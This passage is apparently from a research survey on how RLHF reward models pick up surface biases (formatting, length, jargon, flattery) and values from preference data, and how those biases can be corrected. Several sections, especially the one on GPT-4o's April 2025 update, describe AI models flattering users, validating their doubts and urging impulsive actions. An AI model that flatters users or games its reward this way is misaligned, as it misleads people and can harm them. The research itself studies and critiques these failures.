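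People share some of these preferences, but more weakly. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, 39% of the preferred answers and 32% of the rejected ones contained a list, while 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the rejected ones contained bold text. When GPT-4 judged answers on AlpacaEval, 43% of the ones it preferred and 17% of the ones it rejected contained bold text.

Even a small difference in the data can lead a reward model to favor a surface feature. In a standard version of UltraFeedback, 3.2% of preferred answers and 2.6% of rejected ones use bold text. A reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on pairs drawn from UltraFeedback chose the bold version in 89% of the controlled pairs.

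They then tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. A reward model trained without any pairs containing bold text or lists chose bold in 57.5% of the controlled pairs and lists in 51%. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the other was the same answer without it. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for bold rose to 88% and the preference for lists to 77.5%. With only 0.14%, the preference for lists was already 71.5%.

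The conditions in this experiment were ideal for producing the bias. The two answers in each added pair differed only in format, so nothing else could explain the label, and no other pair in the data contradicted this pattern. In ordinary datasets, lists appear in both preferred and rejected answers. The result shows that a network can learn the bias from very little evidence when nothing contradicts it, but ordinary pairs with lists would probably have a smaller effect if they made up the same 0.7% of the data.

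The opening of an answer can also reveal which answer was labelled as preferred. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut every answer in a dataset to a fixed share of its length before training a reward model. With the Skywork data, training on full answers gave 75.9% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 76.4% for the first 40% of each answer and 69.9% for the first quarter. With another dataset, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 72.2% when they kept only the first half of each answer.

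A reward model can't learn from an argument's final steps if its training data leaves them out, so these results suggest that much of what it usually learns from appears early in an answer. What appears early needn't be superficial, since many answers state their conclusion in the first sentence, as in the paper's example of whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. But refusals, tone and formatting also show up early, and cutting both answers by the same percentage preserves which one is longer.

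### Do reward models go further than people?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared how people and reward models respond to length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model and the double rewriting introduced by Reber and colleagues to produce 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people, three AI judges and four reward models trained on the Skywork data evaluated each pair.

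The results varied a good deal between features. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. But on jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs, mostly because the models chose the jargon-heavy or vague version more often than people did. The AI judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, people chose it in about half, and the reward models chose it slightly less often than people.

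Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a response having more of a feature and being preferred was 0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. But the two correlations have opposite signs, so on average the models favoured what people slightly disliked, rather than just exaggerating human taste.

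Reward models lean on surface features partly because of their training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Controlled pairs can't show that training inflated a 54% tendency into something much larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 54.4% chance of winning corresponds to a score advantage of only about 0.18. But if two answers differ only in jargon, even that small advantage decides the comparison, so a reward model that had learned the tendency exactly would choose jargon in 100% of such pairs. These percentages, including the 89% for bold text, measure how consistent a bias is rather than how large it is.

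### How optimisation magnifies a small advantage

Small advantages matter because reinforcement learning accumulates them. With the KL penalty, the policy that earns the most is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that 10% of the SFT model's answers use jargon, that jargon adds 0.18 points, and that nothing else affects the score. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of jargon increase by a factor of about 35, and the best policy uses it in about 80% of its answers. Real training runs usually stop well before this optimum, but they move towards it.

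The effect in this example can occur even if the reward model isn't faulty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same argument about agreeing with the user, and treats sycophancy more as a feature of people's preferences than as a failure of reward modelling. According to the summary of the theory in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the covariance between agreement and reward among the starting model's answers. Roughly, the model becomes more sycophantic if its answers that agree with the user already score higher on average than its other answers. The theory also yields a correction to the reward, but nobody has yet tested it in a full training run.

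Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of amplification. They biased a reward model towards bold text and lists, then used it to train a model that rarely used bold. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO, in which the reward model keeps scoring the policy's newest answers, increased the use of both formats more than a single round of DPO on the same number of prompts. In a separate experiment, even the reward model whose data contained no bold text or lists made a policy use more of both.

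### What a reward model memorises

The reward model's own training can strengthen surface features as well. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, investigated this by comparing how well reward models predict a choice when they have trained on it and when they haven't. For a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, they define counterfactual memorisation as

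$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l)\mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l)\mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

where the averages run over many reward models trained on different parts of the data. If models that saw a pair give the actual choice a probability of 0.95 and the others give it 0.40, the score is 0.55, and the models must have memorised something specific to that pair. If the two figures are 0.90 and 0.88, a general rule was enough.

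Verhoeven and colleagues used 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 English pairs from Community Alignment. They drew 25 overlapping subsets from each dataset and trained a separate 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each subset. Each pair was in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They kept each user's pairs together when assigning them to subsets, so that a model couldn't learn someone's taste from their other choices and apply it to a held-out pair.

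They then described each answer by 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it was a refusal, and added information about the users and the models that wrote the answers. They trained a small network to predict the memorisation scores from these inputs. It explained 39% of the variation in the scores on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. To find which inputs mattered, they used a standard method that divides a prediction among its inputs.

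PRISM users scored every answer from 1 to 100. Reward models fitted the pairs they were trained on better when the two scores were further apart, but they did hardly any better on such pairs if they had not seen them in training. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation, because an ideal reward model would use general rules for obvious cases and memorise only close ones.

That interpretation is debatable. These pairs were easy for the person who rated them but not for the reward models, which couldn't predict them especially well when they were held out. The PRISM training loss also contained a term based on the difference in users' scores, which may have produced some of the effect. Community Alignment had no such term and showed a similar pattern, but its measure of preference strength had to come from prompts that several people had answered, and only about 2% of its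 conversations start from a prompt that the researchers supplied.

On PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, the identity of the language model was the strongest predictor of memorisation. The reward models never received this information, but they ranked the 21 models in nearly the same order as the users did. They often failed on held-out pairs where users preferred an answer from a generally unpopular model, and they had memorised many such exceptions among the training pairs.

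Recognising a good model's style is a reasonable way to predict which answer people will like, since good models write better answers. But this helps little in reinforcement learning, where all the answers come from one policy, and it could teach that policy to imitate a popular model's mannerisms. Fein and colleagues found a related weakness in newer reward models, whose scores rose or fell depending on how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

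One model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so the reward models there couldn't use this shortcut. They did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The models had apparently memorised something about how the dataset was collected.

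On held-out pairs, the reward models did well when the preferred answer was the longer, more complex or more compliant one, and poorly when it was shorter or a refusal. These features affected performance less on training pairs, because the models had memorised the exceptions. In many of the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the preferred answer was very brief, sometimes a single word. By contrast, measures of sycophancy contributed little overall, and the models did worse on held-out pairs when only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question.

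In their 2023 study of length, Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models barely distinguished the answers in most training pairs, and they suspected that a few easy pairs were dominating training. Verhoeven and colleagues' models fitted most of their training pairs but still relied on length for new ones. So fitting more training pairs doesn't remove the reliance on length unless what the model learns also applies to new pairs.

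A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave much the same results on PRISM, with slightly more memorisation. Leading reward models are larger and train on far more pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one pass through the data, but Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three, so normal training probably produces less memorisation. Their findings are associations, and the scores for individual pairs are noisy because each pair was held out of only five runs.

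### Why the Bradley–Terry loss encourages shortcuts

The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers' scores even after the model ranks them correctly. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that this makes training favour pairs with a clear winner, where a wider gap reliably lowers the loss.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the loss has the largest gradient on pairs that the model gets wrong. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the predicted probability of the actual choice, which is 0.12 when the preferred answer leads by 2 points and 0.88 when it trails by 2. Whether the gradients from similar pairs point in the same direction matters more.

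In a hypothetical group of 100 pairs, the answer that complies with the request beats a refusal 90 times. The best single score gap for this group is 2.2 points, which cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33. In another group, people choose between two careful answers about a controversial subject, and one side wins 55 times out of 100. The best gap here is 0.2 points, which lowers the loss by only 0.005. Learning the rule for the first group therefore lowers the loss more than 70 times as much as learning the rule for the second.

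The rule raises the loss on each of the ten exceptions in the first group from 0.69 to 2.3. If no other simple feature connects them, the network can lower that loss only by memorising them individually. Memorising them doesn't help with a new exception, so the network applies the rule to it.

This account fits the findings on length and compliance, but it is untested because Verhoeven and colleagues trained only with Bradley–Terry losses. Any loss that averages over pairs would favour common patterns in a similar way, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss might not help much.

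### Style against honesty

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tried to observe how preference training works inside a language model. They worked with the policy directly, without a separate reward model. Their method freezes the model's weights and uses a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity at one layer into thousands of features with readable descriptions. A small added network, the adapter, learns which features to strengthen or weaken so that the model favours the preferred answers in UltraFeedback.

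Ferrao and colleagues used another language model to sort the features into "style", such as list formatting and punctuation, and "alignment", such as ethics, safety and honesty. They then switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured the training loss, where lower is better.

| Changes switched off | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
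| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All (original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

They conclude that the model learns to treat style as a proxy for quality, and relies on it far more than on concepts like honesty. The table supports this for the smaller model, where switching off style removed 58% of the improvement and switching off alignment removed 1%. For the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%, and more than half of the improvement remained with both switched off.

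A further experiment weakens the claim for the larger model. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a new adapter that couldn't touch style features, it reached a loss of 2.62, almost as good as the original 2.46. The larger model had used style but hardly needed it. (The smaller model only reached 3.90 without style.)

There are also two problems with the comparison itself. UltraFeedback's ratings cover helpfulness and following instructions as well as honesty, and features for understanding a question or giving a useful answer might belong to neither category. A win for style over "alignment" is therefore not a win for style over substance. The other problem is that the adapter ruined the models' writing. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of loss left the larger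 model's mathematics score at 78%, so it may not work through the same features. (It did lower the smaller model's score, from 53% to 4%.)

This study shows that changing style is one effective way to lower a preference loss, but not that preference training generally teaches style instead of honesty.

### Remedies

Discarding the biased pairs is the simplest remedy, but it wastes data. Zhang and colleagues had to delete 57% of their pairs to remove bold text and lists. They compared this with an extension of *ODIN*'s method, in which the reward model has one output for quality, $r_Q$, and another for format, $r_F$, and only the first serves as the reward after training. An extra term in the loss keeps the two apart:

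$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r_Q + r_F) + \lambda\big(|\rho(r_Q, n)| - \rho(r_F, n)\big)$$

$n$ is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, $\rho$ is a correlation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The extra term is smallest when quality is uncorrelated with $n$ and format is strongly correlated with it.

The next table gives the share of controlled pairs in which each reward model chose the formatted version, followed by its accuracy on RewardBench.

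| Training | Bold | Lists | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Biased pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Separate outputs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Separate outputs removed the bias with almost no loss of accuracy, but only after Zhang and colleagues corrected for how rare bold text is. Many training batches contain none, which makes the correlation meaningless, so they grouped the pairs that had the format and skipped the extra term for the rest. Without this correction, removing the bias towards bold lowered accuracy on Chat from 98% to 84%.

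The method needs a program that can count the feature, which is easy to write for list items but hard for vagueness. It also removes any preference for the format, including the one people really have. The accuracy figures wouldn't show that loss, because Zhang and colleagues left out the pairs in which only one answer used bold text or lists.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterfactual data instead. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained on the new pair with the original preferred answer still labelled as preferred. On average, the share of pairs that the reward models ranked differently from the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same.

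Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Length improved by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not originally favoured either feature more than people did. In the new pairs, the response with the feature always loses, so the pairs can reduce a model's preference for the feature but can't show how much people like it. Anyone using the method has to measure human preferences first and apply it only to features the model favours more than people do.

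It's also possible to correct a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues averaged its internal activity over verbose answers and over concise ones, took the direction $p$ from one average to the other (scaled to length 1), and removed that direction from the activity $h$ for each new answer:

$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

The correction narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers in the mathematics test, and similar corrections reduced the penalty for hedging and a bias towards answers in certain positions. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 didn't fall significantly. But the method didn't work well for sycophancy or for the preference for particular models' styles, which no single direction seems to capture.

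Causal methods aim to separate what makes an answer good from what merely accompanies good answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits a reward model's internal representation into a part that should determine the score and a part that shouldn't. On mathematics answers, this model's scores varied much less with length than those of ordinary reward models, which tended to give long answers lower scores. The difficulty is knowing what belongs in each part. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this can't be determined from preference data without further assumptions, because people could make the same choices for many different reasons.

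Correcting a reward model's bias toward one surface feature can leave other biases in place. *BA-DPO* (2026) cites evidence that reward models still prefer certain formats after a correction for length. Benchmarks can hide an overcorrection. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the label. In the Focus domain, it found mainly length and formatting, and the rejected answers tended to be longer and more formatted. A reward model that penalized these features too heavily would score higher there.

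Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts it to another feature or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because a policy trained on the corrected reward writes new answers, and the fixed set may contain nothing like them. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with the evidence needed to rule out these two failures. For example, neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues trained a policy with their corrected reward models, which they tested on existing pairs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend applying each correction to at least two policies, through training or best-of-$n$ sampling, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

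## Which values do reward models take from preference data?

Two answers can differ in length or formatting, and also in value-laden content, meaning judgements about harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or politics. An answer that explains how to read a partner's private messages treats doing so as acceptable, while a refusal does not, whatever the tone of either. The line between values and style isn't always clear. For example, a confident tone can seem purely stylistic, but it also raises a question of honesty when the answer might be wrong.

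### What the conversations are about

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to count the values in preference data. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for articles on "human value" and sorted the themes they found into seven groups. Five researchers then assigned one group to each of 6,501 texts from Anthropic-HH. All five labelled a trial batch of 200 texts, and their agreement was 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

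| Value | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 2,403 | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.1% |

Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to all of Anthropic-HH, to WebGPT and to a collection of GPT-4's answers to instructions. They checked 500 of its decisions by hand and found 84% correct. Wisdom and knowledge was the most common category in all three datasets, accounting for 78% of WebGPT, 67% of the GPT-4 answers and 34% of Anthropic-HH. Justice and rights was the least common, at 0.04%, 0.17% and 1.76% respectively. They conclude that the datasets favor useful information and underrepresent civic and social values.

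These labels mostly describe what the user asked for. A request for the nearest flu vaccination counts as information seeking, and a question about which branch of the military is largest counts as wisdom. The classifier sorted the preferred and rejected texts in Anthropic-HH separately, and the shares were almost identical. Wisdom made up 33.84% of the preferred texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice made up 1.76% of both. The categories are therefore very little help in understanding what people chose. The shares are so close partly because the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each text. The two texts in a pair share the prompt and any earlier conversation, so it must often have read much the same words twice.

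A reward model can still learn from a rare topic. A topic that makes up 1.76% of Anthropic-HH has about 3,000 pairs, and a reward model can learn to favour bold text when it is preferred in only 0.7% of the training pairs. Obi and colleagues have a better argument about variety, which is that questions about justice, unlike bold text, differ so much that a few thousand pairs can't cover them.

Some preferred answers in the data were objectionable in themselves. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the preferred answer suggested changing the definition of a woman. The label means only that this answer was preferred to another, which may have been worse.

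### What training changed in the scores

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant to find out what a reward model learned from the same dataset. One version was trained on general comparisons of answers and summaries, and the other on those comparisons plus Anthropic-HH. GPT-4 Turbo marked every text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were "target" features, which training should instil. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features, which a reward model might pick up by accident.

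They then fitted the reward model's scores with

$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + \sum_j \beta_j\,t_j(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

where $t_j$ is 1 if the text has feature $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that the features leave unexplained. The term $\alpha_x$ is the same for both texts in a pair, so it absorbs the topic. Each $\beta_j$, which Revel and colleagues call the feature's imprint, therefore depends on how the two answers differ.

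Training on Anthropic-HH raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers differ only in that one is harmless, the harmless answer's chance of being preferred rises from 30% before this training to 89% after it. If they differ only in that one is eloquent, the eloquent answer's chance falls from 80% to 69%. So this reward model learned a value from preference data, and that value outweighed at least one prominent feature of style. But "harmless" was a single yes-or-no label, and the reward for refusing also rose, so the model may have learned little more than to favour refusals of alarming requests.

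The later version still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the human label in only 34% of the pairs that both versions had ranked wrongly, compared with 86% of those both had ranked correctly. Revel and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo have similar concepts of help and harm, which sometimes differ from the annotators'. Noisy labels could also explain much of this. GPT-4 Turbo had no preference in 73% of the pairs, and the later version's 74% accuracy is within the range of maximum accuracies that human disagreement allows on similar data.

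In a further test, another language model rewrote about 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping their meaning. Accuracy fell by 3 points. Of the features tracked, only positive sentiment had a significant effect, and it was small. When the rejected answer became more cheerful, the odds of a new error rose by 12%.

Values also appear among the internal features of newer reward models. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse-autoencoder features and trained it on the Skywork data. One feature associated with preferred answers responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and another responds to calculations and programming. GPT-4o wrote these descriptions from examples, so the first feature might respond to the topic of ethics rather than to ethical behaviour.

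### Extracting a rubric from a reward model

Revel and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to look for. Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI developed ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), which instead searches for a rubric whose criteria make an AI judge agree with a reward model.

For each pair, the reward model gives a probability $p$ that the first answer is better, and the judge, after reading the rubric, gives a probability $q$. The search tries to minimise the average of

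$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This measure is zero when the reward model and the judge agree exactly. If the reward model gives 80%, the measure is 0.09 when the judge gives 60% and 0.83 when the judge gives 20%. It is therefore about nine times as large when the judge clearly contradicts the reward model as when the judge agrees with less confidence.

A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics. The judge, which never changes, applies each one to a set of pairs, and reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics that agree closely with the reward model. The program then adds notes on what worked to the writer's prompt and repeats the process. In one search of about 1,000 steps, the early rubrics had many special rules, such as a cap on the total score for an answer that broke a formatting instruction. Later rubrics dropped most of these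 rules and agreed better with the reward model on new pairs.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the choices of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The broad headings of the two rubrics overlap a good deal, since both include accuracy and following instructions. The rubrics differ in how they treat conflicts between two good qualities.

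| Situation | General users' rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete output might contain errors | Values it highly despite minor inaccuracies | Prefers a minimal refusal to invented details |
| Important information is missing | Marks down a refusal to guess if the user invites speculation | Prefers one targeted question to a half-answer |
| The user has a view | Accepts the premise and confirms it confidently | Marks down excessive validation |
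| The assistant could offer more | Rewards unrequested suggestions | Marks down extras that overshadow the request |

Taste explains only part of the contrast. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, and the experts knew OpenAI's policies, so their choices partly reflect rules that its designers had written. The rubrics are also descriptions written by a language model. Sodhi and colleagues measured how well each rubric worked as a whole, not whether each line accurately described the reward model, and quite different rubrics might have fitted equally well.

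On general users' data, rubrics fitted to the reward model's verdicts were about 76% accurate on new pairs, while rubrics fitted to the users' raw choices were about 64% accurate. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices and so gives the search a cleaner target. Disagreement between people can't account for the missing 24%, because a reward model always gives the same verdict on the same pair. Some of it will be near-ties, and the rest is behaviour that the rubric and judge failed to reproduce. The judge would presumably also agree with the reward model fairly often without any rubric, in which case the rubric accounts for only part of the 76%.

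ARGO also worked outside chat. For a reward model trained on human comparisons of web pages, it produced a rubric that put content, layout and typography above working controls. In one example, the reward model preferred the better-looking of two pages even though that page's buttons were broken.

Nobody has yet shown that a model trained against an edited version of such a rubric, say one without the line about accepting the user's premise, would lose the behaviour. Sodhi and colleagues name testing this as the next step. They also warn that optimising for the general users' preferences could make a model agree too much, as happened with GPT-4o a year earlier.

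### The sycophancy of GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model far too quick to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

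OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment that separated the effects of the changes. OpenAI also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

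If the explanation is right, reward signals that are all meant to capture a good answer can have opposite effects on the same value. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings record how someone feels right after reading an answer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". When people compared two answers side by side in the controlled pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, they chose the flattering one only about half the time. People may show a different preference when they rate a single answer to their own question.

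OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. Human judges can share a reward's bias too, and here OpenAI relied on user approval to evaluate a reward that user approval had shaped.

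### Values from the base model

Some of a reward model's values may come from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues gave ten leading open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2.

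Two of these reward models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mainly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of computer code.

Christian and colleagues then compared the reward models' rankings with those of visitors to a website that asks people which of two things they rank higher. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two reward models. The most troubling gap was for "Black people", which the visitors ranked around 200th out of about 7,500 items and the reward models ranked 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that identity groups appear in preference data mostly in harmful requests and rejected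 answers, so a reward model learns to give lower scores to any mention of them. If so, the models learned this from preference data, although nobody meant to teach it.

The visitors may not represent people in general, and reward models don't usually score single words. But the difference between "love" and "freedom" held up when Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the test with 54 versions of the prompt and a standard psychological word list. The list covers "agency", meaning individual goals and ability, and "communion", meaning relationships with others. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no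 agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

The same split appears in the language models themselves, before any reward training. One way to see it is to run the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty backwards, which turns any two models into a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. This is the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2. The raw ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. With Gemma as model 1 and Llama as model 2, the token with the highest reward was "Freedom", and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". They compared 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models, and "Freedom" came out ahead of "Love" in every one.

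These comparisons can't rule out that the developers used different preference data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. On the 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference, but a third family of models, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly from each other after more than 630,000 pairs, though that developer's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may also preserve its leanings.

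This is to be expected if most preference pairs have no bearing on the question. Training changes a reward model only along the dimensions in which paired answers differ, and two recipes or two explanations of compound interest rarely differ in whether they favor freedom or love. On values that the pairs don't cover, the reward model keeps the base model's leaning. The size of the effect on a trained policy is less certain, because the evidence comes from the words that reward models score highest, not from policies trained on those scores. The policy usually starts from a pretrained model too, so it has leanings of its own.

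### Political and demographic lean

Studies also suggest that reward models' political lean can come from sources other than political preferences in the data. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested open reward models on left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and every model scored the left-leaning statements higher. The study then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the explicitly political content that it found in the data. The new models still leaned left in 11 of 12 cases. The base models may already have had the lean, or something about the wording of true statements may be associated with left-leaning positions.

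There is some evidence that political leanings are already present in the base model. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Olmo 3's stances pointed in the same direction at every reported stage of training and differed only in strength. It favoured environmental protection and a larger welfare state, for example. Base models in general gave a weak signal, partly because they don't follow instructions well, so later training may have made an existing lean easier to see as well as stronger.

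Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whose opinions reward models match by having seven of them score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned each model's scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but ranking the groups by how well each model matched them gave similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Prompts that asked a model to take a particular group's point of view didn't remove the bias.

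That result seems inconsistent with the left-leaning scores, and the method may explain part of the discrepancy. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a two-answer question. A reward model that scores the popular answer 0.1 points higher produces a split of 52 to 48, for a match of 0.92 out of 1. One that scores it 3 points higher produces 95 to 5, for a match of 0.65, though both models favour the same answer. Narrowly spread scores therefore look representative, and they match the most divided groups best. The consistent ranking could partly reflect which groups disagree most among themselves.

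### Manner, refusals and trade-offs

Preference data may teach a reward model mostly which style of answer to favour, along with which requests should be refused. Most of the conversations that Obi and colleagues labelled were requests for information. Directness and structure are among the features that most consistently predict people's choices. The clearest value-laden features concern refusals, which LMArena's voters voted against even when the request was toxic. The largest imprint Revel and colleagues found was harmlessness. Leanings on larger questions, such as freedom versus love or left versus right, seem to depend a good deal on the base model.

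This reading wrongly treats manner as free of values. When someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the model is fairly sure but not certain, it can answer with confidence or add that a pharmacist should check. The two answers may differ by only one sentence, which a classifier would label as a difference in tone. Yet scoring one higher implies a judgement about how much risk of harm is acceptable for the sake of a clear answer. Deciding whether to accept a user's premise involves a similar choice between respecting their judgement and telling them that they are mistaken. The general users and the experts in OpenAI's study differed on these points.

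The two readings are compatible. Ordinary preference data probably covers a narrow range of values, but those values come up in a great many conversations, because almost any question can raise a choice between confidence and caution. A designer who replaces the reward model with a simple reward still makes that choice, even without mentioning honesty. For example, a formula that multiplies length by relevance scores a fluent false answer as highly as a true one of the same length and relevance.

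### Are choices evidence of values?

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that anyone can infer values from choices between answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a preference is a "thin" concept: it ranks one option above another without recording why. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty, helpfulness or health, and those reasons determine what they would choose in a new case.

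Suppose an annotator prefers the answer that declines to help someone read a partner's messages. The annotator may care about privacy, worry about the law, or have found the other answer badly written. These reasons lead to different choices when the next user is a parent who wants to read a young child's messages. A reward model trained on the first choice has to generalise to the second case, but the label doesn't record the annotator's reason.

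Choices also reflect mistakes as well as values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that we can't separate what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it by looking at behaviour alone, even if we favour simple explanations. For example, crowdworkers who overlook false claims in an authoritative answer give it the same ratings as they would if they valued authority above truth.

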